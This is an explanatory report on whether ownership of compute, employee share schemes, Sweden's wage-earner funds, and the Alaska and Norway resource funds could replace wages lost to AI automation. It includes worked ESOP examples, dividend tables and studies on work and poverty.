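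Running such a model at home doesn't save much money. If the card generates 60 tokens a second, it produces 216,000 an hour. Buying that many at 50 cents per million would cost about 11 cents, almost exactly what the electricity costs. A small model's tokens are probably cheaper than average, so buying them may cost less than generating them at home. Each token costs less to generate if the card handles many requests at once, but few households have that many.

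The main benefit is control. A household with its own computer and a downloaded model can keep using them if an AI company raises its prices, restricts its service or goes bankrupt. That could be valuable to someone who runs a small business with AI, but it wouldn't do much to help a household pay its rent.

### Losing value without a change in the law

Household compute schemes, unlike rooftop solar, have no long track record. Credits look especially fragile because the issuer can change what they buy without taking them away. A company that owes everyone a billion tokens could supply them from a weaker model, limit use at busy times, or charge more credits per task. A claim on a particular model, such as Altman's slice of GPT-7, loses much of its value when a better model comes out. A legal right to a percentage of all compute would be harder to weaken, but a government would have to measure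 the total and make companies hand over their share.

Hardware that a household owns is safer from this kind of change. Regulators in Nevada had to hold proceedings and pass new rates to make solar panels less valuable, and the owners fought the new rates and won. But when a new chip lowers the rent an old one earns, the owner has no decision to appeal. The household has to buy another machine every few years to keep its income, which is difficult if it has lost its wages and spent the rent.

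A share in a data centre company avoids some of this, because the company can replace old machines out of its revenue before it pays dividends. But keeping a constant share of the world's compute requires much more than replacing old machines. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cumulative computing power devoted to frontier AI models doubles every six months. If total capacity grew that quickly, a household that owned a fixed amount of computing power would have a sixteenth of its original share after two years.

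## Does employee ownership protect workers whose jobs are automated?

Unlike households that buy solar panels or accelerators, workers in an ESOP, the US retirement trust that holds an employer's shares, usually pay nothing, because the company buys the shares out of its earnings. But workers receive shares only while they work there, and the company normally buys back their shares after they leave. How well an ESOP protects someone whose job is automated therefore depends on how many shares that person has accumulated, when the company pays for them, and at what price.

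### How an ESOP buys a company

Suppose a founder is selling a company worth $20 million, with 100 workers who earn $60,000 each. NCEO's *How does a leveraged ESOP work?*, a guide from the National Center for Employee Ownership, describes a purchase with borrowed money. Ignoring interest, it could go like this:

1. The company borrows $20 million from a bank and lends it to a new trust. The company has 10 years to repay the bank, and the trust has 20 years to repay the company.
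2. The trust buys all 1 million shares from the founder and puts them in a "suspense account", where they belong to no individual worker.
3. The company contributes $1 million a year to the trust and deducts it from its taxable profit. The trust hands the money straight back as a loan repayment.
4. Each repayment releases 50,000 shares into workers' accounts, typically according to pay and length of service. If everyone counts equally, each worker gets 500 shares a year.
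5. Workers gain a permanent right to their shares, or "vest", over up to six years.
6. After a worker leaves, the company buys back the shares at fair market value. If the shares don't trade on an exchange, an appraiser estimates their price, usually once a year.

The shares are worth little at first, because the company has just taken on $20 million of debt. If the business itself stays worth $20 million, a share is worth $10 after five years, when the company has repaid half the bank loan, and $20 after ten. A worker who was there from the start has $25,000 in shares after five years and $100,000 after ten.

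Other kinds of employee ownership give a dismissed worker something different:

| Arrangement | Each worker's stake | What a dismissed worker takes away |
|---|---|---|
| ESOP | Shares in an individual account | Cash for vested shares, sometimes years later |
| UK employee ownership trust | None; the trust holds shares for the workforce as a whole | Only the bonuses already received |
| Worker cooperative | A membership stake and one vote | The stake, and usually any profit credited to the member |
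| Stock options | A right to buy shares at a fixed price | The gain on vested options, if the price has risen and the worker buys in time |

The British trust offers the least to someone who loses a job, since even a worker with 20 years' service has no shares to sell. But it keeps its shares for future employees, and the company never has to buy out workers who leave. The United States has fewer than 100 such trusts, and its worker cooperatives employ only about 13,520 people, according to NCEO's *New DOL Report on Its Employee Ownership Initiative*. Stock options are more common there, but companies can choose who gets them, whereas an ESOP generally has to include all employees.

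### How much do ESOP workers own?

About 10.9 million current employees, or 8% of the US private-sector workforce, are in an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), according to NCEO's *A Statistical Snapshot of ESOPs* (2026). Most work for listed companies, where the ESOP is often part of an ordinary retirement plan, and only 2.1 million are in private companies' plans. Employer shares make up 9% of plan assets in listed companies and 66% in private ones, according to NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026), which works out to about $13,000 and $83,000 of employer shares per participant. At a 4% payout rate, $83,000 provides about $3,300 a year.

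Published averages are often much higher. Rutgers' *Federal Data/Datasets on Employee Share Ownership* (2024) gives $165,000 per employee, but this counts all the assets in the plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs)* (2025) says such totals probably overstate holdings of employer shares. *ESOP Renaissance* (2026), a lobbying plan, compares an average ESOP balance of $230,000 with a median 401(k) balance of $38,176, which is unfair because one is an average and the other a median. 401(k) Specialist reported more useful figures in 2023, with a median of $80,500 for ESOP workers and $30,000 for a typical 401(k) participant.

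Older workers have had longer to build up shares. Rutgers puts average ESOP assets at $312,000 for employees over 55, which would provide about $12,500 a year. That is a useful addition to a pension, but only about a fifth of a $60,000 wage.

### Do employee-owned companies keep people in work?

Employee ownership could also help workers before they sell any shares, by making companies stronger or layoffs rarer. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples covering 56,984 firms and found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ownership therefore accounts for about 0.16% of the variation in performance between firms.

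The relationship is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.05. But the correlation was only 0.02 in US samples, compared with 0.06 elsewhere, and the interval for private companies included zero. O'Boyle and colleagues also calculated that firms with employee ownership performed 35% better than others on average. They advise caution with that number because it doesn't control for other differences, such as firm size.

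A newer estimate is more favourable. Rutgers' *Employee Share Ownership and Labor Productivity* (2026) finds that adopting an ESOP raises output per worker by 5.6% to 6.7%, after accounting for management practices, capital, materials, union status and the number of employees. It uses a large, nationally representative sample of workplaces, while many earlier studies covered only listed companies. Both results can be right, because productivity varies so much between firms that a 6% advantage explains very little of the variation.

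Employee owners report far fewer layoffs than other workers. In a US survey, 3.8% of employee owners and 10.9% of other workers reported in 2010 being laid off in the previous year. In 2014 the figures were 1.6% and 9.6%. *Does employee ownership improve performance?* (Kruse, 2016) adjusts these figures for tenure, occupation, age, sex, race and education. Private companies with employee ownership were also half as likely as comparable firms to close or go bankrupt over 12 years. During the pandemic, 26.9% of ESOP companies cut pay, compared with 57.3% of others, according to a study in NCEO's *ESOPs and Employment Data*.

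Workers don't seem to pay for their shares through lower wages. A study of all US ESOP adoptions between 1980 and 2001 found that wages stayed the same or rose afterwards. In another study that Kruse cites, each extra dollar of employer stock was associated with 94 cents of extra household wealth, so the shares replaced little of workers' other saving.

Some of these advantages probably come from which companies adopt ESOPs. A bank won't lend $20 million to a company that looks likely to fail, and NCEO itself points out that only solid performers may be able to become ESOPs. Comparing the same company before and after adoption removes permanent differences between companies, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that founders sell when business is going well. In the layoff survey, someone who lost a job last year may also not have been at the new employer long enough to receive shares,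 and adjusting for tenure may not fully correct for this.

Laboratory experiments with random assignment find higher productivity in groups that work as employee-owned "firms". But when Kruse wrote his review, nobody had run a true field experiment on employee ownership. Del Sordo (2024), in *The Role of Employee Ownership, Financial Participation, and Decision-Making*, calls the performance effects slightly positive but often marginal, which seems fair. The effect on layoffs may be bigger, but it is probably smaller than the survey gap.

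It's also unclear how well the layoff evidence applies to AI. A company that keeps its staff through a recession will need them again when demand recovers, but if AI can permanently do a worker's job for less, keeping that worker costs the company money every year.

### Losing the job and the savings together

An ESOP worker can lose a wage and savings in the same bankruptcy. United Airlines' employees agreed to pay cuts in 1994 in exchange for 55% of the company, and it went bankrupt in December 2002. At Enron, an energy company, workers had more than half of their 401(k) savings in its shares, which fell from about $90 in 2000 to under $1 by the end of 2001. (Enron's losses came mainly through its 401(k), so they illustrate the danger of owning employer shares more than a fault in ESOPs.)

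United's workers had given up wages for their shares. In a typical ESOP, the shares come on top of normal pay, so a worker whose company fails ends up no poorer than one who never had shares. ESOP firms also fail less often. If 20 in 100 ordinary firms closed over 12 years, Kruse's figure implies that about 10 in 100 similar ESOP firms would. An ESOP worker would then be less likely to lose the job, but if the firm closed, the worker would lose the value of the shares as well.

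Most ESOP participants also have access to other retirement savings. In the Congressional Research Service's data for 2022, 88% were in plans that combine an ESOP with a 401(k). These plans average over 13,000 participants, and some smaller companies run a separate 401(k) instead. According to NCEO, workers can also move part of their ESOP account into other investments once they are 55 and have been in the plan for ten years, but this does not help a 40-year-old whose industry is automating.

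### A company that automates half its jobs

Suppose the company in the example automates 50 of its 100 jobs after ten years, once it has repaid the bank. It saves $3 million a year in wages. If buyers value such a company at about seven times its annual profit, the savings add roughly $20 million to its value, leaving aside taxes and the cost of the AI. The company is now worth $40 million.

Each dismissed worker who was there from the start has 5,000 shares. Even recent hires would probably keep what is in their accounts. When an employer dismisses more than a fifth of a plan's members, US tax authorities generally presume that the plan has partly ended, and the dismissed members then vest in full.

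The price a departing worker gets for their shares depends on the plan's rules. The law firm Bradley's *ESOP Q&A* (2024) explains that a company can "segregate" the worker's account, which means replacing the shares with other investments before paying the money out. If the company does this at the last appraised price, the worker gets $20 a share and misses the gain from automation. If the account stays in company shares, the worker gets the later price, whether it is higher or lower.

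| Value per person | Company gains, leavers get old price | Company gains, leavers get new price | A rival automates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dismissed workers | $100,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| 50 remaining workers, shares they already have | $233,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| 50 remaining workers, shares still to come | $467,000 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Agency staff, contractors and people never hired | $0 | $0 | $0 |

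The remaining workers do best because half the shares are still in the suspense account, and only people on the payroll can receive them. The dismissed workers helped earn the profits that repaid the whole bank loan, but they get none of these remaining shares. The remaining workers have to keep their jobs for another ten years to collect them all, and the company may automate again before then.

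In the last column, a competitor uses AI to take the company's customers, and the company's value falls to $5 million. This is the main weakness of employee ownership as protection against AI. Workers at a call centre own part of the call centre, not the AI company that replaces it. The $40 million in the other columns is also a high estimate if every company in the industry automates, because competition could force them to pass the savings on to customers.

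Even the better price doesn't replace a wage. At a 4% payout rate, $200,000 provides $8,000 a year, or 13% of the $60,000 the worker used to earn. Spending the capital instead would cover a little over three years of lost wages, before tax.

The money may also arrive late. Under the rules in NCEO's *ESOP Participant Distribution Rules*, a dismissed worker can wait up to six years for the first payment, and the company can then spread payments over another five years. In practice, according to NCEO's *When do ESOP companies typically distribute account balances to employees?*, about half of ESOP companies pay within a year and about a third wait five years. Some companies can hold back shares bought with a loan until the trust has repaid the loan, which in the example could take another ten years. According to the ESOP Association's *ESOP Distributions*, only companies that pay ordinary corporation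 tax can do this. These companies sponsor about a third of private companies' ESOPs.

Companies have a reason to delay buyouts, since 50 at once would cost $5 million to $10 million. Private companies' ESOPs already paid out more in 2023 ($25.1 billion) than they received in contributions ($15.6 billion).

Automation also makes it harder to keep transferring shares just when they would matter most. The company can generally deduct contributions only up to 25% of participants' pay. With 100 workers, the limit is $1.5 million a year, which is above the $1 million contribution. With 50 workers, it falls to $750,000, and the company would have to extend the trust's loan or find another way to fund the repayments.

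Departing workers also depend on an honest appraisal. A founder selling to an ESOP typically picks the appraiser and benefits from a high price, while the company and its remaining owners benefit from a low price when the company buys out dismissed workers. The US Department of Labor has never finalised a rule on how to determine the price. It proposed one in January 2025, but the incoming administration froze all pending regulations a few days later. The department's benefits agency has also taken ESOPs off its list of national enforcement priorities (Bloomberg Law, *Benefits Agency Reports Recent Employee-Owned Company Growth*, 2026).

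### People without shares to collect

Governments and charities have no shares to give their employees. Self-employed people already own their businesses, but a freelance translator's business may be worth nothing once AI does the translating. ESOPs generally cover only full-time employees over 21, according to NCEO. Companies also commonly require employees to work 1,000 hours in a year to receive shares for that year, according to accounting firm BDO's guide *Designing a New ESOP*. These rules would exclude many part-time and seasonal workers.

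Young people are even harder to include. Someone who leaves school after a company has automated its entry-level jobs never gets an ESOP account. A British-style trust keeps shares for future workers, but it can't help people the company never hires. Expanding ESOPs would therefore most help people who already have steady jobs and can keep them long enough to build up a stake.

### Tax relief that gets expensive

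ESOPs have had tax advantages in the United States since the 1970s, with support from both parties. Congress has been less willing to pay for promoting them. It authorised grants for state programmes in 2022 but provided no money until it allocated $2 million for 2026, and the federal office responsible has one full-time employee. The industry wants much more, including an exemption for ESOPs from the limits on contributions (*Legislative Opportunities to Protect and Enhance ESOPs*, 2026), which would help with the payroll problem above. *ESOP Renaissance* sets out a plan to present ESOPs as "the AI workforce policy solution" within two to three years.

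Tax relief for employee ownership can become expensive if it proves popular, as it did in Britain. From 2014, owners who sold a controlling stake to an employee ownership trust could avoid capital gains tax on the sale. The government expected the whole scheme to cost less than £100 million a year by 2018–19, but the relief alone cost £600 million in 2021–22 and was on course to reach £2 billion by 2028–29, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. About half of the relief went to the largest 10% of sales, Employee Benefits reports.

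On 26 November 2025 the government halved the relief, with immediate effect. Sellers now pay an effective rate of 12%, or £600,000 on a £5 million gain. The government expects this to raise £985 million in 2030–31 (*Capital Gains Tax*, 2025). The accounting firm RSM UK expects fewer owners to sell to trusts as a result. But workers at companies already sold to trusts lost nothing, because the change applies only to new sales.

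### Sweden's attempt to include all workers

In the 1970s, Sweden's main trade union confederation proposed giving workers a collective stake in all large companies, instead of relying on each owner to sell. Its chief economist, Rudolf Meidner, wanted companies with more than 50 or 100 employees to issue new shares each year, worth 10% to 20% of their profits, to funds controlled by unions.

The funds would eventually have owned most of Swedish business. If a company earned 10% a year on its shareholders' capital and paid the funds a fifth of that in new shares, it would issue 2% more shares every year, and the funds would reach a majority in about 35 years. If it earned 20%, they would need about 18 years. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives a similar range of 20 to 35 years.

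The Social Democratic Party's leaders thought this too radical and weakened the plan several times. Under the 1983 law, five regional funds bought shares on the stock market with money from a payroll charge and a tax on profits. Unions held seven of the nine seats on each board, but no fund could have more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. By the end of 1991, the funds together owned just 2.6% of the stock market (Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*).

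Even this version met fierce opposition. Employers organised a march against the funds on 4 October 1983 that drew between 75,000 and 100,000 people. Public opposition to the proposal had already risen from 38% in September 1981 to 57% in August 1982. The Social Democrats still won the 1982 and 1985 elections, in which voters ranked the funds sixth and then sixteenth among their most important issues.

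Poor returns don't explain why Sweden's wage-earner funds ended. *Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) found that the funds generally met their financial objectives but gave workers little influence over companies. Westerberg is less positive because his figures include the fall in share prices in 1990 and 1991. The funds were SEK 7.7 billion ahead of their target at the end of 1989 but finished SEK 2.3 billion short. They also trailed the stock market by 1.5% or 5%, depending on which government agency did the comparison.

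A centre-right government won power in 1991 and made abolishing the funds its first bill. It gave about SEK 6.5 billion to two new venture capital funds, whose shares went partly to the companies that had paid the profits tax. Most of the rest went to research foundations. The government spread the money this way to stop a future Social Democratic government from bringing the funds back. Selling quickly cost about SEK 3 billion, according to the state auditor.

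Workers had no individual accounts in these funds and received no dividends. The returns were meant for the public pension system, so abolishing the funds took nothing from anyone's own savings. That probably made them easier to abolish, though the employers' campaign and the Social Democrats' own doubts mattered too. Britain's Labour Party in 2018 and Bernie Sanders in 2019 later proposed collective funds that would pay dividends directly to employees of large companies. Under either plan, a worker whose job disappeared would presumably have lost the dividend as well.

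## What have Alaska's and Norway's wealth funds done for households?

Alaska's and Norway's state investment funds have lasted much longer than Sweden's wage-earner funds did. Alaska's fund received its first deposit in 1977 and Norway's in 1996. Both get their money from natural resources, mainly oil, rather than from a levy on companies' shares or profits. Norway spends its fund's money through the public budget. Alaska does the same with most of its money but also pays residents a cash dividend every year.

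### How a resource fund works

A country can sell its oil only once. A resource fund turns the proceeds into investments that can keep paying after the oil has run out:

1. *Money in.* The state deposits some or all of its resource revenue.
2. *Investment.* Professional managers buy shares, bonds, property and other assets.
3. *Spending rule.* A formula limits how much the state takes out each year.
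4. *Money out.* The state spends the withdrawal on services or pays it to residents.

If F is the fund's value, W the withdrawal, r the return after inflation and R the new deposits, the value a year later is:

(F − W) × (1 + r) + R

A wealth fund, like a household's portfolio, loses purchasing power when withdrawals exceed its return after inflation, unless new deposits make up the difference. If a fund with no new deposits earns 4% after inflation and the state withdraws 5% of it every year, it loses about a fifth of its purchasing power in 20 years.

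| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2026 | $91.9 billion | Nearly NOK 23 trillion ($2.4 trillion) |
| Value per resident | $124,000 | NOK 4 million ($420,000) |
| Money in | At least a quarter of the state's oil, gas and mining royalties | All the state's net petroleum revenue |
| Spending rule | 5% of the fund's average value in recent years | About 3% of its value, averaged over good and bad years |
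| Yearly withdrawal per resident | $5,100 | $11,000 |
| Where it goes | State services and the dividend | The national budget |

The Alaskan value is from the state corporation that manages the fund (APFC, 2026), and the Norwegian value is from Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*. The dollar figures for Norway use an assumed exchange rate of 9.6 kroner to the dollar.

Alaska bases its 5% withdrawal on the fund's average value over five of the previous six fiscal years, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). This protects the budget from sudden market falls. If a fund that had been worth $100 billion for years dropped to $70 billion and stayed there, a 5% withdrawal based on current value would fall at once from $5 billion to $3.5 billion. With the five-year average, it would fall by $0.3 billion a year. The average also lags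 behind a growing fund, so Alaska's $3.8 billion withdrawal in fiscal year 2026 was only 4.5% of the fund's value at the start of that year.

Neither fund comes close to replacing wages. If Alaska paid out its whole withdrawal in cash, each dividend recipient would get about $6,100, a tenth of a $60,000 wage. If Norway did the same, each resident would get about $11,000. A Norwegian family of four would get about $45,000, but the government would then have to fund about a quarter of its spending some other way.

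### What Alaskans receive

Alaska pays the same dividend to every eligible resident, including children. In 2024 it paid 624,489 people, or 84% of the population. The table's figures up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

| Year | Payment per person | Share of a $60,000 wage |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | 3.5% |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 1.7% |
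| 2017 | $1,100 | 1.8% |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2.7% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | 2.7% |
| 2020 | $992 | 1.7% |
| 2021 | $1,114 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 5.5% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 2.8% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | 2.0% |

Three of these payments include "energy relief", which legislators added when high oil prices brought in extra revenue. The relief was $662 in 2022, $298 in 2024 and $200 in 2026. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) confirms the latest total.

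Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or about $3,300 in 2025 dollars. For someone who received every payment in the official series from 1982 to 2026, the dividends totaled about $55,000, less than one year's wage of $60,000.

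Alaska's dividend gives families more because children receive the same amount as adults. In 2026 a family of four received $4,800, or 8% of one $60,000 wage. In 2022 it received $13,136, or 22%. But the payment varies so much that a family can't plan around it. Between 2022 and 2023 this family's dividends fell by almost $7,900, regardless of whether anyone in the family had a job.

Alaskans also can't sell their claim to the fund's future dividends. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* shows that the state banned people from signing their dividends over to anyone except government agencies, first by regulation in 1989 and then by statute in 1992. However, a 1998 change let private creditors with a court judgment take up to 80% of a payment.

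### Do people work less?

The best-known study of the dividend's effect on work is *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* by Jones and Marinescu (2022). Every Alaskan became eligible at about the same time, so there was no group within the state to compare them with. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska before the first dividend, and estimated the effect in each later year as:

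Alaska's rate − Σ (weight of each state × that state's rate)

They then repeated the procedure for other states, as if each had introduced a dividend in 1982, to see how often a gap that large would appear by chance.

Alaska's dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people in work. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, but that recipients spent their dividends locally, which created enough jobs to make up for it.

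*Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, by Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, found slightly less favourable effects over the shorter term, using the timing of the payment and its changes from year to year. In the months after a larger dividend, women worked fewer hours and men were more likely to have a job. Overall, an extra $1,000 per person reduced work by about 0.8% over a year.

These results should reassure people who worry that a modest dividend would make a population stop working. They say much less about a payment large enough to live on. Someone who gets $1,000 or $2,000 a year still needs a wage, whereas someone who gets $60,000 may not. Synthetic control also has only one Alaska to study, and its oil economy boomed and crashed in the first few years of the dividend for unrelated reasons. (If AI has already eliminated the jobs, a weaker incentive to work matters less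 anyway.)

### Poverty and children

A small payment can make a noticeable difference to people with little income. *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (Berman and Reamey, 2016) compared household incomes with and without the dividend, correcting for payments that census surveys miss. It estimated that the dividend lifts 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year, about 2% to 3% of the population. In a 2018 study, Berman found that the dividend reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to 22%. Both estimates assume that people would earn the same without the dividend, which seems reasonable given its small effects on work. Most of the years they cover had larger dividends than 2025 and 2026.

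Researchers have used the variation in payments to study children as well:

- *Birth weight.* Chung, Ha and Kim (2016) found that an extra $1,000 raised average birth weight by only about 18 grams, but reduced the number of babies with a low birth weight by around 14%.
- *Obesity.* Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found that an extra $1,000 lowered the probability that a young child was obese by up to 4.5 percentage points.
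- *Abuse and neglect.* Bullinger, Packham and Raissian found that an extra $1,000 in the first months of a child's life made a referral to child protection services by age three about 10% less likely.

The obesity effect looks surprisingly large for $1,000, so another study needs to confirm it. The findings on birth weight and child protection are easier to believe, because a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can matter a lot to a family behind on rent.

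Some effects are harmful. Another study by Watson, Guettabi and Reimer found 14% more substance-abuse incidents on the day after the payment and 10% more over the following four weeks, but also 8% less property crime. Most of the harm seems to come from paying everyone a lump sum on the same day, and monthly payments might avoid it.

### How the dividend became a budget item

Alaskans created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which requires the state to deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in it. The state may use the deposited money only for investments that produce income, but legislators can decide what to do with the earnings.

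The dividend came later. Its supporters wanted to give every Alaskan a personal reason to defend the fund (Fortune, 2025). A 1980 law would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the law because it treated newer residents as inferior, and the legislature switched to equal payments.

The legislature also wrote a formula into state law. The state adds up the fund's realised income over five years, takes 21% of the total and sets aside half of that for dividends:

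Dividend per person = (½ × 21% × five years' income) / number of recipients

Realised income includes dividends, interest and gains on assets the fund has sold, but not paper gains. If the fund realises $4.5 billion a year and 620,000 people qualify, each gets about $3,800. For more than 30 years the state followed the formula almost automatically. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had no statewide sales tax, so oil money paid for both the government and the dividend.

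That became impossible when oil prices fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to below $30 in early 2016. The state ran deficits of more than $3 billion a year, and in June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. Each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the formula was law and that the governor had no power to veto the transfer. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in August 2017. The state constitution forbids legislators from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The formula is still in state law, but the ruling means it isn't binding. The legislature has to approve the money every year, and the governor can veto it.

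In 2018 Alaska's legislature limited its annual withdrawals from the fund's earnings to 5.25% of the fund's average value, and to 5% from the 2022 fiscal year. It also began regularly using the earnings to pay for services. The law didn't specify how much of each withdrawal should go to dividends, and legislators have argued about it in every budget since.

### Dividends, schools or taxes

About two-thirds of the revenue that Alaska's legislators can spend freely now comes from the fund. A $1,000 dividend for some 620,000 people uses about 16% of the $3.8 billion withdrawal. Under the old formula, the 2025 dividend would have been about $3,800, according to Fortune, and would have used 62% of the withdrawal, leaving the state $1.7 billion less for schools, health care and other spending.

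Governor Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election on a promise to restore full dividends. In 2019 he tried to pay for them with deep budget cuts, including to the state university, which set off a campaign to remove him from office. The legislature paid $1,606 that year. In 2025 Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 and legislators approved $1,000. The May 2026 budget deal again set the dividend at $1,000, plus the $200 for energy costs, and included a one-time increase in education funding, according to KSTK (2026).

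Cutting the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. Each person received $2,800 less in 2025 than under the old formula. That is 9% of income for a single person who earns $30,000 and less than 1% for one who earns $300,000. An income tax would take more from the higher earner, and would also apply to people who work in Alaska's oilfields and fisheries but live in other states. A wealthy resident therefore has good reason to prefer a smaller dividend to a new income tax.

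The dividend gave voters a reason to defend the fund, but not to accept taxes. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Most Alaskans would presumably like a large dividend, good schools and no income tax, and when oil revenue no longer covered all three, the dividend was the easiest to cut. Even so, the state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, and few similar programmes have a comparable record.

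### Why the principal has done better

Alaska's politicians can't spend the fund's principal without amending the constitution, which takes two-thirds of both legislative houses and a majority of voters. But they can cut the dividend with an ordinary majority in a budget vote, or a governor can cut it alone with a veto.

Alaska's fund keeps its principal and its earnings reserve in separate accounts. On 30 June 2026 the principal was $59.4 billion, with another $14.4 billion in unrealised gains. The remaining $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend.

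The principal is still exposed to inflation. Legislators are supposed to move money from the earnings reserve to the principal each year to preserve its purchasing power, but the constitution doesn't require it. For the 2026 fiscal year, APFC estimated the necessary transfer at $1.5 billion, and the legislature transferred nothing. New royalties added only $535 million, so the principal lost some of its real value without legislators having to vote for a cut.

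The split also means that if the earnings reserve runs out, the state can't withdraw anything, even with tens of billions of dollars in the principal. In 2023 the Juneau Empire reported that independent observers thought the reserve could run out within four years. Over the previous five years the fund had returned 7.9% a year, about one percentage point less than it needed to cover inflation and the withdrawals. Markets then improved. The fund returned 12.4% in fiscal 2026 and realised a record $8.2 billion, so for now the reserve is less likely to run out.

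APFC wants to merge the accounts into a single endowment. The state could then make its yearly withdrawal without worrying about which account the money was in. But the principal would lose its separate protection, so a merger would be safe only with a firm limit on withdrawals, preferably in the constitution. A merger wouldn't guarantee anyone a dividend unless the constitutional amendment did so explicitly.

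### What has protected Norway's rule

Norway's spending rule is a guideline that parliament adopted in 2001, not a constitutional limit, and a majority could exceed it in any budget. Under the rule, withdrawals should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget.

The 3% is an average over time, so the government can spend more in a recession and should spend less in normal years. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* estimates that withdrawing 2.7% in normal years would average about 3% over time. The government withdrew more than 3% during the pandemic and was back below that level within a few years.

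The main parties have mostly agreed to follow the rule. Even the right-wing Progress Party, which had long campaigned to spend more oil money, kept to it in government between 2013 and 2020. No Norwegian receives a dividend, so politicians can't win votes by promising a bigger one. Norwegians also pay substantial income and sales taxes. The fund covers about a quarter of government spending, whereas Alaska's fund provides two-thirds of the state's discretionary revenue.

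Norway has also been lucky, because a percentage limit is easy to respect while the fund is growing. Its value more than doubled between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026. The government has kept to nearly the same percentage while spending far more money:

| | 2024 | 2026 budget proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | NOK 410 billion | NOK 579 billion |
| Share of the fund | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Share of government spending | 21.5% | 26.8% |

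The rule hasn't stopped spending from growing within a year either. The government originally planned to withdraw NOK 460 billion in 2025, according to IPE. A year later the ministry put the figure at 534 billion, partly because parliament had agreed to increase support for Ukraine. For 2027 the government proposed NOK 608.4 billion, again 2.7% of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026)). A budget deal on 25 November added 7.4 billion, which barely changes the percentage (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026)).

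A long market slump would be a much harder test. The fund fell from above NOK 20 trillion to just under 18 trillion between February and April 2025, a loss worth more than three years of withdrawals, but it recovered over the summer. If it fell by 30% and stayed there, the 2027 withdrawal would be about 3.9% of the fund, and returning to 3% would mean cutting it by some NOK 135 billion, or 22%. The rule lets the government do this gradually. Norwegians would get worse services or pay higher taxes, and the people who depend most on public services would probably lose the most.

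Exchange rates add to the uncertainty. In 2025 the investments of Norway's fund earned about 15%, or NOK 2.4 trillion, but a stronger krone offset nearly half of that gain in kroner (European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*).

### Who decides what the fund may own?

Norway's central bank runs the fund, but politicians set its ethical rules. In 2025 the fund was criticized for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the war in Gaza, and it sold some of them. It also excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar because the Israeli military used its equipment. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg then suspended the work of the Council on Ethics, the independent body that recommended which companies to exclude. He had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies.

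NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the proposals a government committee delivered on 15 October 2026. The council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The central bank would decide, and would normally try to change a company's behaviour before selling its shares. The fund could also buy shares in some companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies.

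The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the Labour government needs to pass its budget, immediately attacked the nuclear proposal, as did some Labour politicians. The Progress Party supported it and argued that the fund shouldn't be a tool of foreign policy (Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026)). The government hasn't yet decided what to adopt.

None of this has endangered the spending rule. But Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether Norway can keep high ethical standards when its welfare state depends on the fund's returns. Although excluding a few of the fund's 7,000 companies makes little difference to those returns, excluding the largest technology companies could make a big one. Citizens who want to influence companies through the fund may therefore have to accept less money for services.

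### From oil to a global portfolio

Both funds invest oil revenue in a much broader set of assets. Norway's fund holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries and doesn't invest in Norway itself. Alaska's also invests worldwide. If oil became worthless, both funds would stop receiving deposits but would keep most of the value of their existing investments. A fund that receives shares in AI companies and keeps them would depend on the same industry for both its deposits and the value of its investments. To diversify as Norway's fund has, it would have to sell those shares at whatever price the market offered.

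## How would a public fund of AI company shares work?

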